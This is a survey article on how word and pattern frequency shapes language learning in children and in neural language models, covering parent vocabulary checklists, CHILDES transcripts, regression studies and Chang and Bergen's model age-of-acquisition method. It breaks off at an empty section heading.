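# Frequency Effects in Language Acquisition: Children, Second-Language Learners and Neural Language Models

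## The kinds of frequency, and what a learner can be tracking

Frequency effects in language acquisition are the ways that how often a learner meets a word or pattern affects how early and how well they acquire it. Psychologists and linguists have documented these effects in children and in adults learning a second language. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting words in text and are also sensitive to how often words and patterns occur. Researchers call the language that reaches a learner the input, which is mostly other people's talk for a child and the training text for a model.

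Children tend to learn common words first. *The ubiquity of frequency effects in first language acquisition* (Ambridge, Kidd and colleagues, 2015) lists the most common first words of American children as "Daddy", "Mommy", "bye", "hi", "uh-oh", "dog", "no", "ball", "baby" and "book". These children hear "coffee" and "computer" less often and learn them later. But the number of times a child needs to hear a word before saying it varies enormously. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may say "ibex" the day after hearing it at the zoo.

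A child can hear a word thousands of times within a few years. *Word Segmentation Cues in German Child-Directed Speech* assembled seven and a half hours of talk to children under two, 16,474 words in all, and estimated that this was about one day's input. At that rate, a child would hear a word that makes up one in every 5,000 about three times a day, or 1,200 times a year. Whether repetition can explain how children learn both "book" and "ibex" depends partly on what counts as a repetition, which can be defined in several ways.

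### Counting in a sample of 24 words

Suppose an adult says this to a child during a game:

> Look, the ball! The ball went up. The dog jumped. You kicked the ball. It went in the box. The dog barked. Go look!

Token frequency is the number of times a particular word or string occurs. Here, the token frequency of "the" is 6 and that of "ball" is 3. Type frequency is the number of different words that follow a given pattern. Three verbs take the past-tense ending -ed ("jumped", "kicked", "barked"), so that pattern has a type frequency of 3. "Went" occurs twice, more often than any one of those verbs, but no other verb forms its past tense the way "go" does, so its pattern has a type frequency of 1.

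Ellis (2002), in *Frequency Effects in Language Processing*, illustrates the difference between token and type frequency with faces. If people build their idea of a typical face by counting tokens, the thousandth glimpse of a friend shifts it as much as the first glimpse of a stranger, but if they count types, only the stranger shifts it much.

Both counts can be absolute or relative. The absolute frequency of "went" is 2. Its relative frequency compares it with a competitor such as "go", which it outnumbers 2 to 1. Ambridge and colleagues cite a study of English plurals in which children often said "two mouse", because they hear "mouse" more than "mice", but rarely "two foot", because they hear "feet" more than "foot".

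Word frequencies are uneven even in this tiny sample. "The" makes up a quarter of it, and nine of its fourteen different words occur only once. Real speech and text are far more uneven. Zipf's law is a rule of thumb that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its frequency rank. If the most common word occurs 60,000 times in a million words, the 1,000th most common occurs about 60 times. On an ordinary scale, a few words like "the" would stretch the axis and squash nearly all the others together at the bottom, so researchers usually work with the logarithm of the count. In base 2, each doubling is one step, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

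There is also a psychological reason for using the logarithm. Ellis and Ogden (2015), in *Language Cognition*, point to the power law of learning, found across many skills, in which practice helps most at the start and less and less after that. Ten extra hearings should matter a lot for a word heard five times and hardly at all for one heard 5,000 times.

| Word | Token frequency | Share of the 24 words | Log (base 2) of the count | Surprisal, ignoring context |
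|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6 | 1/4 | 2.6 | 2 bits |
| ball | 3 | 1/8 | 1.6 | 3 bits |
| dog, went, look | 2 each | 1/12 | 1 | 3.6 bits |
| the other nine | 1 each | 1/24 | 0 | 4.6 bits |

The last column gives each word's surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. From the counts above alone, "ball" has a probability of 3/24, or 1/8, and since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, its surprisal is 3 bits. In every row, log frequency and surprisal add up to 4.6, the logarithm of 24, so without context, surprisal falls by exactly as much as log frequency rises.

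A word's surprisal changes with context. The transitional probability from one word to another is the probability that the second follows, given the first. "The" occurs six times and "ball" follows it three times, so the transitional probability is 3/6 = 1/2, and the surprisal of "ball" after "the" drops to 1 bit. The surprisal of "box" after "the" drops from 4.6 bits to 2.6. Transitional probability and plain co-occurrence counts can rank word pairs differently. "The ball" occurs three times and "it went" only once, but that is the only time "it" occurs, so the transitional probability from "it" to "went" is 1.

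Counts of whole strings should be compared with counts of the words in them. "The ball" is more common than "the dog" by 3 to 2, but "ball" is more common than "dog" by the same ratio, so the difference is not evidence that anyone has stored "the ball" as a unit. Yang (2015), in *For and against frequencies*, makes this argument about "give me", which some researchers think children memorize as a chunk. In transcripts of three American children, "give me", "give him" and "give her" occur in nearly the same proportions as "me", "him" and "her" do on their own. A general rule for combining "give" with a pronoun would produce that pattern too.

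Ambridge, Kidd and colleagues answer in *Authors' response* that stored strings have other signs, such as a slurred pronunciation ("gimme"). They also point to an experiment in which children repeated common four-word strings ("a cup of tea") better than rarer ones ("a cup of milk"), with the frequency of the single words and word pairs controlled. That experiment is better evidence for stored strings than a frequency count alone, because it deals with Yang's baseline problem.

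### Five theses about frequency

Ambridge and colleagues, psychologists who study child language, organize their review around five theses:

1. Frequency effects exist at every level of language and are of many kinds.
2. Other things being equal, children acquire frequent forms before rarer ones.
3. Frequent forms prevent errors where they are the right choice.
4. Frequent forms cause errors where a rarer, competing form is the right choice.
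5. Frequency interacts with other factors.

The kinds of frequency in the first thesis include the token, type, absolute and relative frequencies above, and the levels range from single words to abstract patterns such as the order of subject and object. The third and fourth theses describe how children's reliance on the forms they hear most can both prevent and cause errors. Children reliably use the third person singular of a verb ("she runs") where it belongs, and it is almost always the form they hear most. But a study of Spanish-speaking children found high error rates where they needed the much rarer third person plural, nearly always because they used the singular instead. The third thesis also covers children's tendency to make fewer errors like "drinked" with common irregular verbs.

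The fifth thesis matters most for what a learner tracks. In the sample, "ball" ends an utterance twice and "dog" never does. One study found that how often a verb ended an utterance predicted its age of acquisition, even after accounting for its total frequency. Another found that the best predictor was how often a word formed an utterance by itself. Ambridge and colleagues conclude that the learning mechanism must be sensitive to the order in which words arrive, and cannot process a whole utterance as one unordered batch.

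Under this framework, frequency effects are present in every domain of child language, and an apparent failure to find one means that researchers misconceived frequency, used too blunt a measure or left some other factor uncontrolled. Yang objects that this makes the claim hard to test ("Heads I win, tails you lose"). The objection is fair against the sweeping version, but each domain also offers a narrower prediction that can fail, namely that frequency still explains some of the variation in age of acquisition once a statistical model includes the other known influences. For question words like "what" and "why", for instance, frequency accounted for 13 to 36% of the variation in order of acquisition.

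On this view, frequency need not be the main factor, or even an important one in every case. Children hear "the" constantly, but it is rarely their first word. They have more reason to remember "cake", because saying it can get them cake.

A learner can be sensitive to frequency without storing counts. Each hearing may strengthen a memory or a neural connection instead. Ellis still calls this counting, but describes it as unconscious and carried out by changes at the synapses. Ellis also notes that people can estimate quite accurately how common words and even pairs of letters are, without ever having set out to count them.

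A learning rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 could explain how learners are sensitive to both absolute and relative frequency without having to choose between them. In the version that Ambridge and colleagues describe, each meaning has a fixed amount of associative strength to divide among words. The meaning "mummy" goes with one word, so every pairing strengthens that link and absolute frequency matters. The meaning "mouse" goes with both "mouse" and "mice", so hearing one word strengthens its link and weakens the other's, and relative frequency matters.

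### Two accounts of acquisition, both compatible with frequency

On the usage-based account, children build grammar from the particular utterances they experience, using general abilities to remember, compare and categorize. Ellis describes this as learning, piece by piece, many thousands of constructions (learned pairings of a form with a meaning, from single words to sentence patterns), from which regularities gradually emerge. Linguists' "rules" describe those regularities. On this view, frequency effects are expected because every utterance leaves a trace and the grammar consists of these traces.

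Nativists hold that children are born with specifically linguistic knowledge, often called Universal Grammar. They emphasize what speakers know without having had evidence for it. Yang points out that people reject certain sentences as impossible, and that counting sentences in the input seems of little help here, because impossible sentences and rare but possible ones are both missing from it. Children also say things that adults do not, such as "Where go?"

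Nativists can still accept frequency effects, because innate knowledge may leave options open for the input to settle. For example, English- and Dutch-speaking children often make errors like "Dolly eat it", and they often hear bare verbs in sentences like "Let Dolly eat it". Children learning Spanish or Italian hear such forms less and make few of these errors. Nativists and usage-based researchers can both explain this difference by frequency. A nativist can say that the child is gathering evidence on an innate yes-or-no question, whether the language marks tense, and that English gives weaker evidence for "yes". A usage-based researcher can say that the child has stored "Dolly eat it" from longer sentences and reuses it in the wrong place.

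Usage-based and nativist accounts disagree over the details of frequency effects. Within English, the verbs that children most often hear bare are the ones they most often leave bare. Ambridge and colleagues, who favor the usage-based side, argue that this follows directly if children store strings they hear, whereas a nativist has to add string storage as an extra assumption. Yang replies that models in which the child sets innate options can easily account for frequency by making each option sensitive to how often the relevant structure occurs. So a frequency effect by itself seldom decides between the two accounts, but evidence about which kind of frequency, and of which unit, predicts the errors might.

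### Measuring what children know

Most large-scale data on early vocabulary come from parents. The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, or CDI, are checklists on which parents mark the words their child knows. Marchman and Dale (2023) explain in *The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories* that parents recognize words on a list, which is easier than recalling them, and report only what the child does now. One form, for 8 to 18 months, covers words the child understands and words the child says. Another, for 16 to 30 months, covers words the child says and early grammar. The American English forms list 396 and about 680 words, respectively, according to *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*. By 2023 Wordbank, an open database of the results, held more than 80,000 completed forms in 38 languages.

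Frank, Braginsky and colleagues (2016) warn in *Wordbank* that some parents overestimate their children and others underestimate them, and that parents' reports of comprehension are probably much less accurate for function words like "of" than for content words. The checklist's designers did not intend a single tick to prove that a particular child knows a particular word. Totals are more reliable, and they agree well with observations of children's speech.

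To study individual words, researchers pool data from many children. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which an estimated 50% of children know it. If 40% of children say "dog" at 15 months and 60% at 17 months, its age of acquisition is about 16 months. *Consistency in Early Vocabulary*, a chapter of a book on the Wordbank data, reports a correlation of 0.80 between the ages of acquisition for understanding and for saying 335 words, averaged over languages. The measure describes a population, so a particular child may have learned "dog" earlier or later than 16 months.

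Researchers usually get frequencies instead from child-directed speech, the things adults say to children, in CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. Its recordings are natural, but *Acquisition of Demonstratives in English and Spanish* notes that the words in a transcript depend on what the family happened to be doing. The archive is also small relative to what children hear. The data for *Sequence structure in children's speech reveals non-linear development* included about 3.2 million words from CHILDES transcripts for ages 18 to 36 months, roughly what one child would hear in six months at the German rate. A word like "ibex" may hardly appear. Because the CDI and CHILDES mostly cover different families, a correlation between them links one group's vocabulary to another group's input.

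### Training a language model

A language model begins as a network with random weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Training consists of one small exercise repeated a vast number of times. The network takes in a stretch of text, say "You kicked the", and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the next one. The training program then computes the surprisal of the word that really came next. With 50,000 words to choose from and no knowledge, the network gives "ball" a probability of around 1/50,000, a surprisal of 15.6 bits. The program nudges each weight in the direction that would have lowered the surprisal and moves on to more text. Some models, of which BERT is the best known, learn instead to fill in hidden words, with text on both sides to go on. (Models in fact work with pieces of text that are often shorter than words. Engineers call these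 pieces "tokens", which has nothing to do with token frequency.)

Repeated adjustments during training push the network toward the transitional probabilities of its input, because matching them minimizes its average surprisal. The network does this without keeping counts. For example, a model might have to predict the next word from "the" alone. In the sample, that word is "ball" half the time, "dog" a third of the time and "box" a sixth of the time. If the model gives each word a probability of 1/3, its average surprisal is 1.58 bits. If it gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the average falls to 1.46 bits, the lowest possible. A real network also uses longer contexts, so it can learn that "kicked the" was followed by "ball" and "in the" by "box".

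Researchers who compare language models with children save copies of the model at intervals during training and test each copy on the same words. A word's age of acquisition for the model is then the training step at which the model meets a set criterion for that word, such as a given drop in surprisal.

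## Word frequency and the order in which children learn words

Children say "ball" long before "the", even though "the" is more frequent. This is consistent with Ambridge and colleagues' claim that children learn frequent words earlier when other things are equal, which they rarely are. In their account, children also tend to learn a word early if it names something easy to identify and picture, if it is easy to say and to pick out of running speech, and if it helps them get what they want. "The" has few of these advantages. A fair test compares words that differ in frequency but match in other properties, and the result depends on which properties researchers manage to match.

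### The reversal across word classes

Goodman, Dale and Li (2008), in *Does frequency count?*, were the first to compare word frequency with age of acquisition for a large set of words. They took the ages for 562 words from CDI reports on children aged 8 to 30 months, and used CHILDES to estimate how often parents say each word. Across all 562 words, children tended to start saying the more frequent ones later. But within a class of words, such as nouns, they said the more frequent ones earlier.

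Both results can hold because the classes differ in frequency. *It's All in the Interaction* (Coffey, Zeitlin and colleagues, 2024) gives averages for 671 words on the American toddler checklist. Adults rated each word's imageability, or how easily it brings a picture to mind.

| Word class | Number of words | Mean log frequency | Mean imageability (1 to 7) | Average share of children who say a word |
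|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social words ("hi", "mommy") | 57 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 54% |
| Nouns | 334 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 46% |
| Verbs and adjectives | 166 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 37% |
| Function words ("the", "from") | 114 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Parents say a typical function word about 13 times as often as a typical noun (a gap of 2.6 on the natural-log scale), yet the function word is only about half as likely to be in a toddler's speech. Because function words are both frequent and learned late, a line fitted to all the words together slopes the wrong way, making it look as if children learn more frequent words later.

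Comparing nouns only with nouns removes this problem, but it does not explain why function words come late. Word classes differ in meaning, sound and position in the sentence, and any of these differences could be responsible. Goodman and colleagues also found that frequency was associated with earlier comprehension only for common nouns. This may reflect how children learn, or it may reflect how hard it is for parents to judge whether a child understands a word like "from". The children in the CHILDES recordings were also three years old on average, so the counts describe speech to children older than the ones who were learning the words.

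### Nine properties of words in ten languages

To find out which differences between words matter, researchers can measure each one and put them all into one statistical model. Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*, did this with CDI reports on more than 32,000 children, covering about 400 words in each of ten languages, including English, Danish, Russian and Turkish. They measured nine properties of each word, five from the word itself or from CHILDES transcripts in the same language, and four from ratings by English-speaking adults, which they applied to its translations.

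For each language, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a child knows a word from the child's age, the word's properties and its class. The model gives every word its own baseline difficulty and its own rate of growth with age. Otherwise, it would treat thousands of reports about "dog" as thousands of independent pieces of evidence about frequency, although they concern only one word. The properties are standardized, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in that property, with the others held constant.

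| Property of the word | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.23 |
| Concreteness | 0.18 |
| How often it forms a whole utterance | 0.17 |
| Average length of the utterances it occurs in | −0.14 |
| How often it ends an utterance | 0.13 |
| Number of speech sounds | −0.31 for saying, −0.07 for understanding |
| Association with babies | 0.08 for saying, 0.19 for understanding |
| Pleasantness | 0.06 |
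| Excitement | 0.003 |

A coefficient of 0.23 multiplies the odds that a child knows the word by about 1.26. If half of children know a word of average frequency, about 56% would know one that is a standard deviation more frequent and otherwise the same. Frequency is the strongest predictor overall, but concreteness and utterance length are nearly as strong, and the number of sounds matters more for whether a child says a word. Braginsky and colleagues note that frequency does not dominate as the literature might suggest. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) reports that frequency does dominate in language models, and that these models have no advantage with concrete words.

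For nouns, concreteness had a slightly larger coefficient (0.44) than frequency (0.36). For verbs and adjectives, frequency had the larger coefficient (0.41, compared with 0.28 for concreteness). Among function words, by contrast, children knew more of the short ones and of those that appear in short utterances. The coefficients are hard to compare directly across the three classes because, as the paper describes the calculation, each one also includes how well children know that class overall. This adds the same amount to every coefficient within a class, so it does not affect the contrast between nouns and verbs, but it probably makes the negative effects for function words look larger than they are.

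Every property except pleasantness and excitement had an effect in the same direction in at least 17 of the 20 analyses (ten languages, with understanding and saying analyzed separately). One exception was that frequency had almost no effect on which words Spanish-learning children understood. The researchers caution that this may be because the Spanish transcripts are unrepresentative. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) supports their caution, finding a strong link between a noun's frequency in speech to Spanish-learning children and the age at which they learn it. The noun's predictability, as estimated by a language model, does not reliably improve predictions of that age beyond frequency alone.

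Here too, the CDI and CHILDES data come from different families, and some of the transcripts are very small. The Russian transcripts contain 32,398 words, roughly two days of one child's input at the German rate, so many checklist words would occur in them once or never. This kind of noise usually pulls a coefficient toward zero, so the true effect of frequency is probably larger than 0.23.

Errors in parents' reports may not cancel out. If parents everywhere tend to overlook that their children understand function words, the data from all ten languages will show the same pattern even though it exists only in the reports. Braginsky and colleagues raise this possibility, and collecting data on more children would not remove the bias.

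### Frequency helps most for words that are easy to picture

A regression that adds up the effects of frequency and concreteness treats an extra hearing as equally useful for every word. Coffey and colleagues argue that almost any theory of word learning predicts otherwise, because a child has to both hear a word and hear it in a situation that reveals something about its meaning, and neither is of use without the other. English-speaking toddlers could easily recognize a yurt, but they almost never hear the word. They hear "the" all day but can make little of it until they know many other words.

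Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child has heard "ball" 1,000 times and that one hearing in ten makes the meaning clear, which gives 100 useful hearings. If the child has heard "the" 20,000 times but only one hearing in 10,000 helps, that gives two. Doubling the input would add 100 useful hearings of "ball" but only two of "the".

Coffey and colleagues tested the prediction on reports for 1,461 American children between 16 and 30 months old. They took word frequencies from 4.8 million words of CHILDES transcripts and hand-checked the words with more than one meaning. Frequency and imageability had almost equal coefficients, 0.92 and 0.93, and the interaction between them was 0.37, which means that each has more effect when the other is high. Hearing a word about six times as often (an increase of one standard deviation) multiplies the odds that a child says it by about 3.3 if the word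 is as easy to picture as the average noun, but by only 1.4 if it is as abstract as the average function word.

Coffey and colleagues found a frequency coefficient four times as large as Braginsky and colleagues did, probably partly because the two studies used different words. Braginsky and colleagues used only words that also appear on the infant checklist, which leaves out very frequent abstract words such as "the" and "think", as well as rarer concrete ones such as "pumpkin". Coffey and colleagues included both kinds, and frequency can explain more when words differ more widely. Even the toddler checklist contains only words that many children learn fairly early, so neither study provides much evidence about rarer vocabulary.

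The interaction was stronger in younger children. They mostly said words that were both frequent and easy to picture, such as "mommy", while older children also learned rare but concrete words ("pumpkin") and common but abstract ones ("nice"). The change was reliable but small, with the interaction falling by about 0.03 for every four months of age. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses a different kind of analysis and finds that the number of exposures a child needs to learn a word also falls steeply with age within each word class.

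Imageability may matter because young children lack the abstract concepts that some words express, or because they have the concepts but get too few clues about which word expresses which concept. Coffey and colleagues favor the second explanation because of evidence from children adopted from abroad, who started learning English between the ages of two and a half and five. These children had the same concepts as other preschoolers, but their first English words were much like those of infants. Older learners can also use the rest of a sentence as a clue, which would explain why imageability gradually matters less.

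The prediction does not follow automatically, however. Coffey and colleagues measured frequency on a log scale, so doubling how often children hear a word raises its measured frequency by the same amount for "ball" as for "the". If the chance of knowing a word depended only on the log of the number of useful hearings, the regression would show no interaction, even if each hearing of "ball" helped far more than each hearing of "the". To produce the interaction they found, a doubling must help less for abstract words. This could happen if many toddlers learn nothing from hearing "the", however often they hear it.

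Two earlier studies found no interaction. Hansen (2017) analyzed reports on 6,574 Norwegian children, and Smolík (2019) did the same for 493 Czech children. Both left out function words and social words, and both predicted a single age of acquisition for each word, whereas Coffey and colleagues predicted whether each child said it. Coffey and colleagues suspect that these choices explain the difference, and they point out that whether an interaction appears depends on the scale of measurement. Nobody has yet run both analyses on the same data in each language to settle the matter. The evidence for the interaction therefore comes from one language, and function words probably account for much of it.

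Even with frequency, imageability and their interaction in the model, the odds that a child said a noun were about 17 times the odds for a comparable function word. So being hard to picture does not fully explain why children learn "the" late. Function words are also short and unstressed, and their meanings depend on the words around them. The model included none of these properties.

### Consistent and varied contexts

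Two words with about the same frequency can differ in how many other words they appear with. *When is a word in good company for learning?* (Unger, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compares "kitty" and "our", which occur 3,429 and 3,435 times in its English transcripts, and "our" appears alongside a much wider range of words. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether this variety helps learners. Hills and colleagues (2010) found that children learn words earlier when those words appear alongside more varied words, while Roy and colleagues (2015), who recorded one child's daily life from 9 to 24 months, found an advantage for words that recur in similar conversations.

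Varied contexts might help a child work out what a word refers to, because the wrong candidates change from one occasion to the next while the right one stays. Consistent contexts might help by making each occasion simpler. Both ideas are hard to test because a frequent word appears near more different words just by occurring more often. Unger and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of all the words in their transcripts and measured variety again. Shuffling destroys every real context but leaves frequency unchanged, so the variety that remains is due to frequency alone. After shuffling, "kitty" and "our" had almost identical variety scores.

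They then removed the part of each variety score that frequency or the shuffled score could explain, and used the rest to predict ages of acquisition in English, Spanish, French and German. In all four languages, children learned words earlier if the words appeared in consistent contexts, whether the researchers counted a word's different neighbors or measured the range of conversation topics it occurred in.

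The second measure provides better evidence because frequency explained only 33 to 61% of the variation in topics. It explained 99% of the variation in the number of neighbors, so the corrected result for that measure depends on the remaining 1%. The results also held within word classes, but each regression had a single predictor, and a word like "kitty" may differ from other nouns in concreteness as well as in the contexts where it appears. A related preprint, *Do young children learn words from the company they keep?*, does control for frequency and other established predictors. It finds that children tend to learn a word earlier if the words around it in everyday speech give clues to its meaning, as when "juicy" suggests that a mango is a fruit.

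### Counting words in the child's own home

Researchers can avoid the mismatch between families by recording the same children whose vocabulary they measure. Tan, Aw and colleagues did this in *Predicting children's early word learning using egocentric videos of their learning environments*, with 1,118 hours of home video filmed from the points of view of 29 children. A word's frequency in a child's own recordings predicted whether that child knew it, as did its length in sounds and the complexity of the sentences around it. Measures from a child's own recordings predicted that child's vocabulary better than the same measures pooled across children. If frequency mattered only because common words happen to be easy, using a child's own counts should make little difference.

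Tan and colleagues also tested whether hearing a word in distinctive contexts, or while the object was in view, helped children learn it, and found no additional effect. This seems to conflict with the findings of Unger and colleagues, but the analyses were exploratory, and 29 children is a small sample for detecting a weak effect.

Predictions of which words a child says may improve only slightly when they draw on that child's own input. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) uses 65 vocabulary reports from 20 children and scores each predictor by how often it ranks a word the child says above one the child does not say. Language models trained on a child's own input improved this score by 0.023, and word frequency alone improved it by 0.030, or about three more correct rankings per hundred pairs of words.

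Because recording is expensive, some researchers ask parents how often their child hears a word. In *Measuring Early Word Exposure in Infants*, parents of 44 infants rated on a five-point scale how often their child heard each of 16 common nouns. The ratings matched how often the nouns occurred in monthly home recordings, and they predicted which nouns the child understood and said, even after accounting for age. But the same parents supplied both the ratings and the vocabulary reports, so a parent who has noticed a child saying "ball" may recall saying it more often. The match with the recordings reduces this concern but doesn't rule out the bias.

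*Children Learn Best From Their Peers* separates speech addressed to a child from other speech nearby. For children aged 12 to 23 months, the frequency of a word in speech addressed to them predicted how often they said it (a coefficient of 0.50), while its frequency in other speech nearby had hardly any predictive value (0.10). By the age of three, the coefficients were 0.72 and 0.57, respectively. A count of every word within earshot would therefore be a poor measure of input for the youngest children.

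Home recordings have their own problem, because a child's vocabulary can also affect how often adults use a word. A toddler who has just learned "truck" points at trucks and says so, and the adults respond by talking more about trucks, so the word becomes more frequent in that home because the child knows it. Counts from other families are cruder, but they avoid this problem because one child's interests cannot change what strangers say to their own children. Frequency predicts vocabulary with both kinds of count, which makes it harder to attribute the result to either flaw.

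### Teaching children new words

An experimenter can remove both difficulties by controlling how often a child meets a word. Schwartz and Terrell (1983), in *The role of input frequency in lexical acquisition*, taught 16 nonsense words over ten sessions to twelve children aged about 13 to 15 months (later summaries sometimes give their ages as one to three years). Each word had four referents, two presented often and two rarely. Ambridge and colleagues give the totals as 20 and 10 presentations, and add that the pairings half of the children met often were the ones the other half met rarely. This kept differences in difficulty between pairings from being mistaken for an effect of frequency.

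The children named the frequently presented referents more often. Because the experimenters set the frequencies, the child's interests and the word's class or sound cannot explain the difference. The result also did not depend on a parent's memory of what the child could say. But the frequent and rare referents shared the same nonsense word, so the experiment varied how often a child met the word together with a particular referent. It is therefore evidence that repeating a pairing helps, but it does not isolate the effect of hearing a word without its referent, as children do when adults talk about things that are out of sight. With twelve children and a few invented words, it also provides little evidence of how much frequency affects the order in which children learn real words.

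Schwartz and Terrell also found that when children had met pairings the same number of times, they learned more if the presentations were spread out than if they came close together. Token counts from transcripts do not show this difference in spacing. A word that comes up once a day for a month has the same token frequency as one that comes up thirty times in one afternoon, but on this evidence a child is more likely to learn the first.

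## Word frequency and the order in which language models learn words

Children learn some words early because the words are easy to picture, easy to say or useful for getting things. None of these reasons applies to a language model trained only on text. The order in which it learns words depends on patterns in the text, so comparing that order with children's can indicate how much of children's word learning such patterns could explain. Chang and Bergen (2021) made this comparison in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* for the words on the CDI checklist.

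### Giving a model an age of acquisition

Chang and Bergen trained four networks from scratch on 852 million words and word pieces from books and Wikipedia. Two of them, GPT-2 and BERT, were transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. The other two were LSTMs, an older design that processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. GPT-2 and one LSTM learned to predict the next word, while BERT and the other LSTM learned to fill in hidden words.

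They kept the 611 CDI words (out of 651) that the models treated as single units, and did the following for each word and each model:

1. Collect up to 512 passages containing the word, from text that the model did not train on.
2. At about 200 points during training, most of them early, have the model predict the word in each passage, and average the surprisals.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these averages, to smooth out the ups and downs.
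4. Set a cutoff halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest average surprisal that the model ever reaches for the word.
5. Find the training step at which the curve crosses the cutoff. The base-10 logarithm of that step is the word's age of acquisition, so step 1,000 counts as 3 and step 10,000 as 4.

For the word "for", a random guess has a surprisal of 14.9 bits, because the models choose among about 30,000 words and word pieces. The next-word LSTM's lowest average surprisal for this word was 4.4 bits, or a probability of about 1/21. The cutoff is halfway between these two values, at 9.65 bits, or a probability of about 1/800.

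The halfway point is modeled on the 50% criterion for children. The choice of 50% matters little, since Chang and Bergen tried cutoffs at every multiple of 10% and almost every significant effect kept its direction. The midpoint of the fitted curve would have been a worse choice. The curve fitted to the word "for", for example, had its top at 156,753.5 bits, so its midpoint would have put the word's age of acquisition at a tiny fraction of the first training step.

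### Frequency in models and in children

Chang and Bergen used five properties of each word to predict its age of acquisition in language models, and ran the same analysis on Wordbank data for American children. They counted word frequencies in the training text for the models and in CHILDES for the children.

| Property | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Frequent words earlier | Frequent words earlier |
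| Length in letters | Longer words earlier | Shorter words earlier |
| Concreteness | No reliable effect | Concrete words earlier |
| Length of the sentences the word occurs in | Words in short sentences earlier (except in the next-word LSTM) | Words in short sentences earlier |
| Word class | Next-word models: verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words. Others: no reliable effect | Nouns first, function words last |
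| Variation explained by log frequency alone | 91 to 94% | 1% |
| Variation explained by all five properties | 92 to 95% | 43% |

The 1% for children understates the effect of frequency because it combines function words with all other words. Once the analysis included the other four properties, frequency had a clear effect in children too. A fairer test is to remove frequency from the full set of predictors and see how much worse the predictions become. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* did this with newly trained GPT-2 models. Without frequency, the share of variation explained fell from 42% to 36% for children, and from 62% to 39% for the models' surprisal. Frequency still has a much larger effect in the models, but the gap is far smaller than 94% against 1%.

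The first words the four models learned included "a", "and", "for", "he", "the" and "to", all among the most frequent 3%. The last included "zebra", "popsicle", "giraffe" and "kitty", all among the least frequent 15%. "Yum", which is useful at mealtimes but seldom appears in books or encyclopedias, was among the last words the models learned and among the first that children said.

Part of the contrast between children and models comes from differences in their input. The frequencies of CDI words in the models' training text and in CHILDES had a correlation of only 0.78, and sentences averaged 15 words in the training text, compared with 4.5 in CHILDES. The training text was also about 45 times as long as the 19 million words that Chang and Bergen estimate a child hears in four years.

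Word length has opposite effects in children and models, which is surprising because the models receive each of these words as a single unit, with no information about its letters. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which makes them harder to predict. In children, the ease of saying a short word may outweigh this disadvantage. The result for concreteness supports a stronger conclusion, that regular contexts alone do not explain why children learn concrete words early. If they did, the models should have learned these words early too, and they did not.

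### From single words to word pairs

Chang and Bergen also compared the models' predictions during training with two simpler sets of predictions. One gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text, whatever the context. The other uses transitional probabilities, based on the previous word for the next-word models and on the words on both sides for the others. Early in training, the predictions of all four models moved toward the single-word frequencies and then away from them. They continued to approach the transitional probabilities for a while longer before moving away from those too.

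In the 24-word sample about the ball, a model in the single-word stage would give "the" a probability of 1/4 at every position, even after another "the". After "the", a model in the word-pair stage would give "ball" a probability of 1/2 and "the" a probability of 0. Later, a model can use more of the preceding words and predict "box" after "It went in the".

These stages probably explain much of the close link between frequency and learning order. "For" makes up much more than one in 800 words of English text, so a model that matches single-word frequencies has already passed the cutoff for "for", even if it has learned nothing about where the word belongs. The surprisal of a word that makes up less than one in 30,000, such as "lollipop", first rises above that of a random guess, because the model has learned that the word is rare. The word can reach the cutoff only when the model starts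 to use context. So the models could hardly have learned "lollipop" before "for" on this measure.

Transformers have no built-in reason to prefer neighboring words, since they can draw on any part of the text before them. Chang and Bergen suggest that the sequence may result from the task of predicting words, whatever the design of the network. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) supports this with an analysis of more than 1,400 saved copies of models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights. The same sequence appeared in transformers and in two newer designs, Mamba and RWKV, and it continued beyond pairs to strings of three, four and five words.

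### Rare words in larger models

Frequency still affects a model's predictions after the single-word stage. Michaelov and colleagues used three measures to predict the probability that a model gives a word: the word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the surrounding words. At the height of the single-word stage, these measures explained 86 to 98% of the variation. That share then fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half in every model for the rest of training.

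Single-word frequency had less influence on larger models, which made better use of longer strings of words. But even these models gave common words more probability than the preceding four words justified, and so gave too little to rare words that fit the context. Michaelov and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which larger models still favored common strings where those strings were wrong, sometimes more strongly than smaller models did.

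The test included only words that every model treats as a single unit, which leaves out many of the rarest words. The largest model had 12 billion weights and was released by 2023. Predicting an ordinary word in a sentence from the web is also different from recalling a fact that few documents mention. The results therefore don't show how often the strongest models of 2026 get rare words and facts wrong because they appeared too rarely in the training data.

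Whether a word occurred in training at all can matter more than anything else. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* trained small models on 100,000 words each, taken from one child's home recordings. Each model predicted new speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. Words missing from the model's training text made up 6% of the test but accounted for 95% of this difference. Many of these missing words may be names, household terms or transcription errors.

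### Other ways to measure what a model has learned

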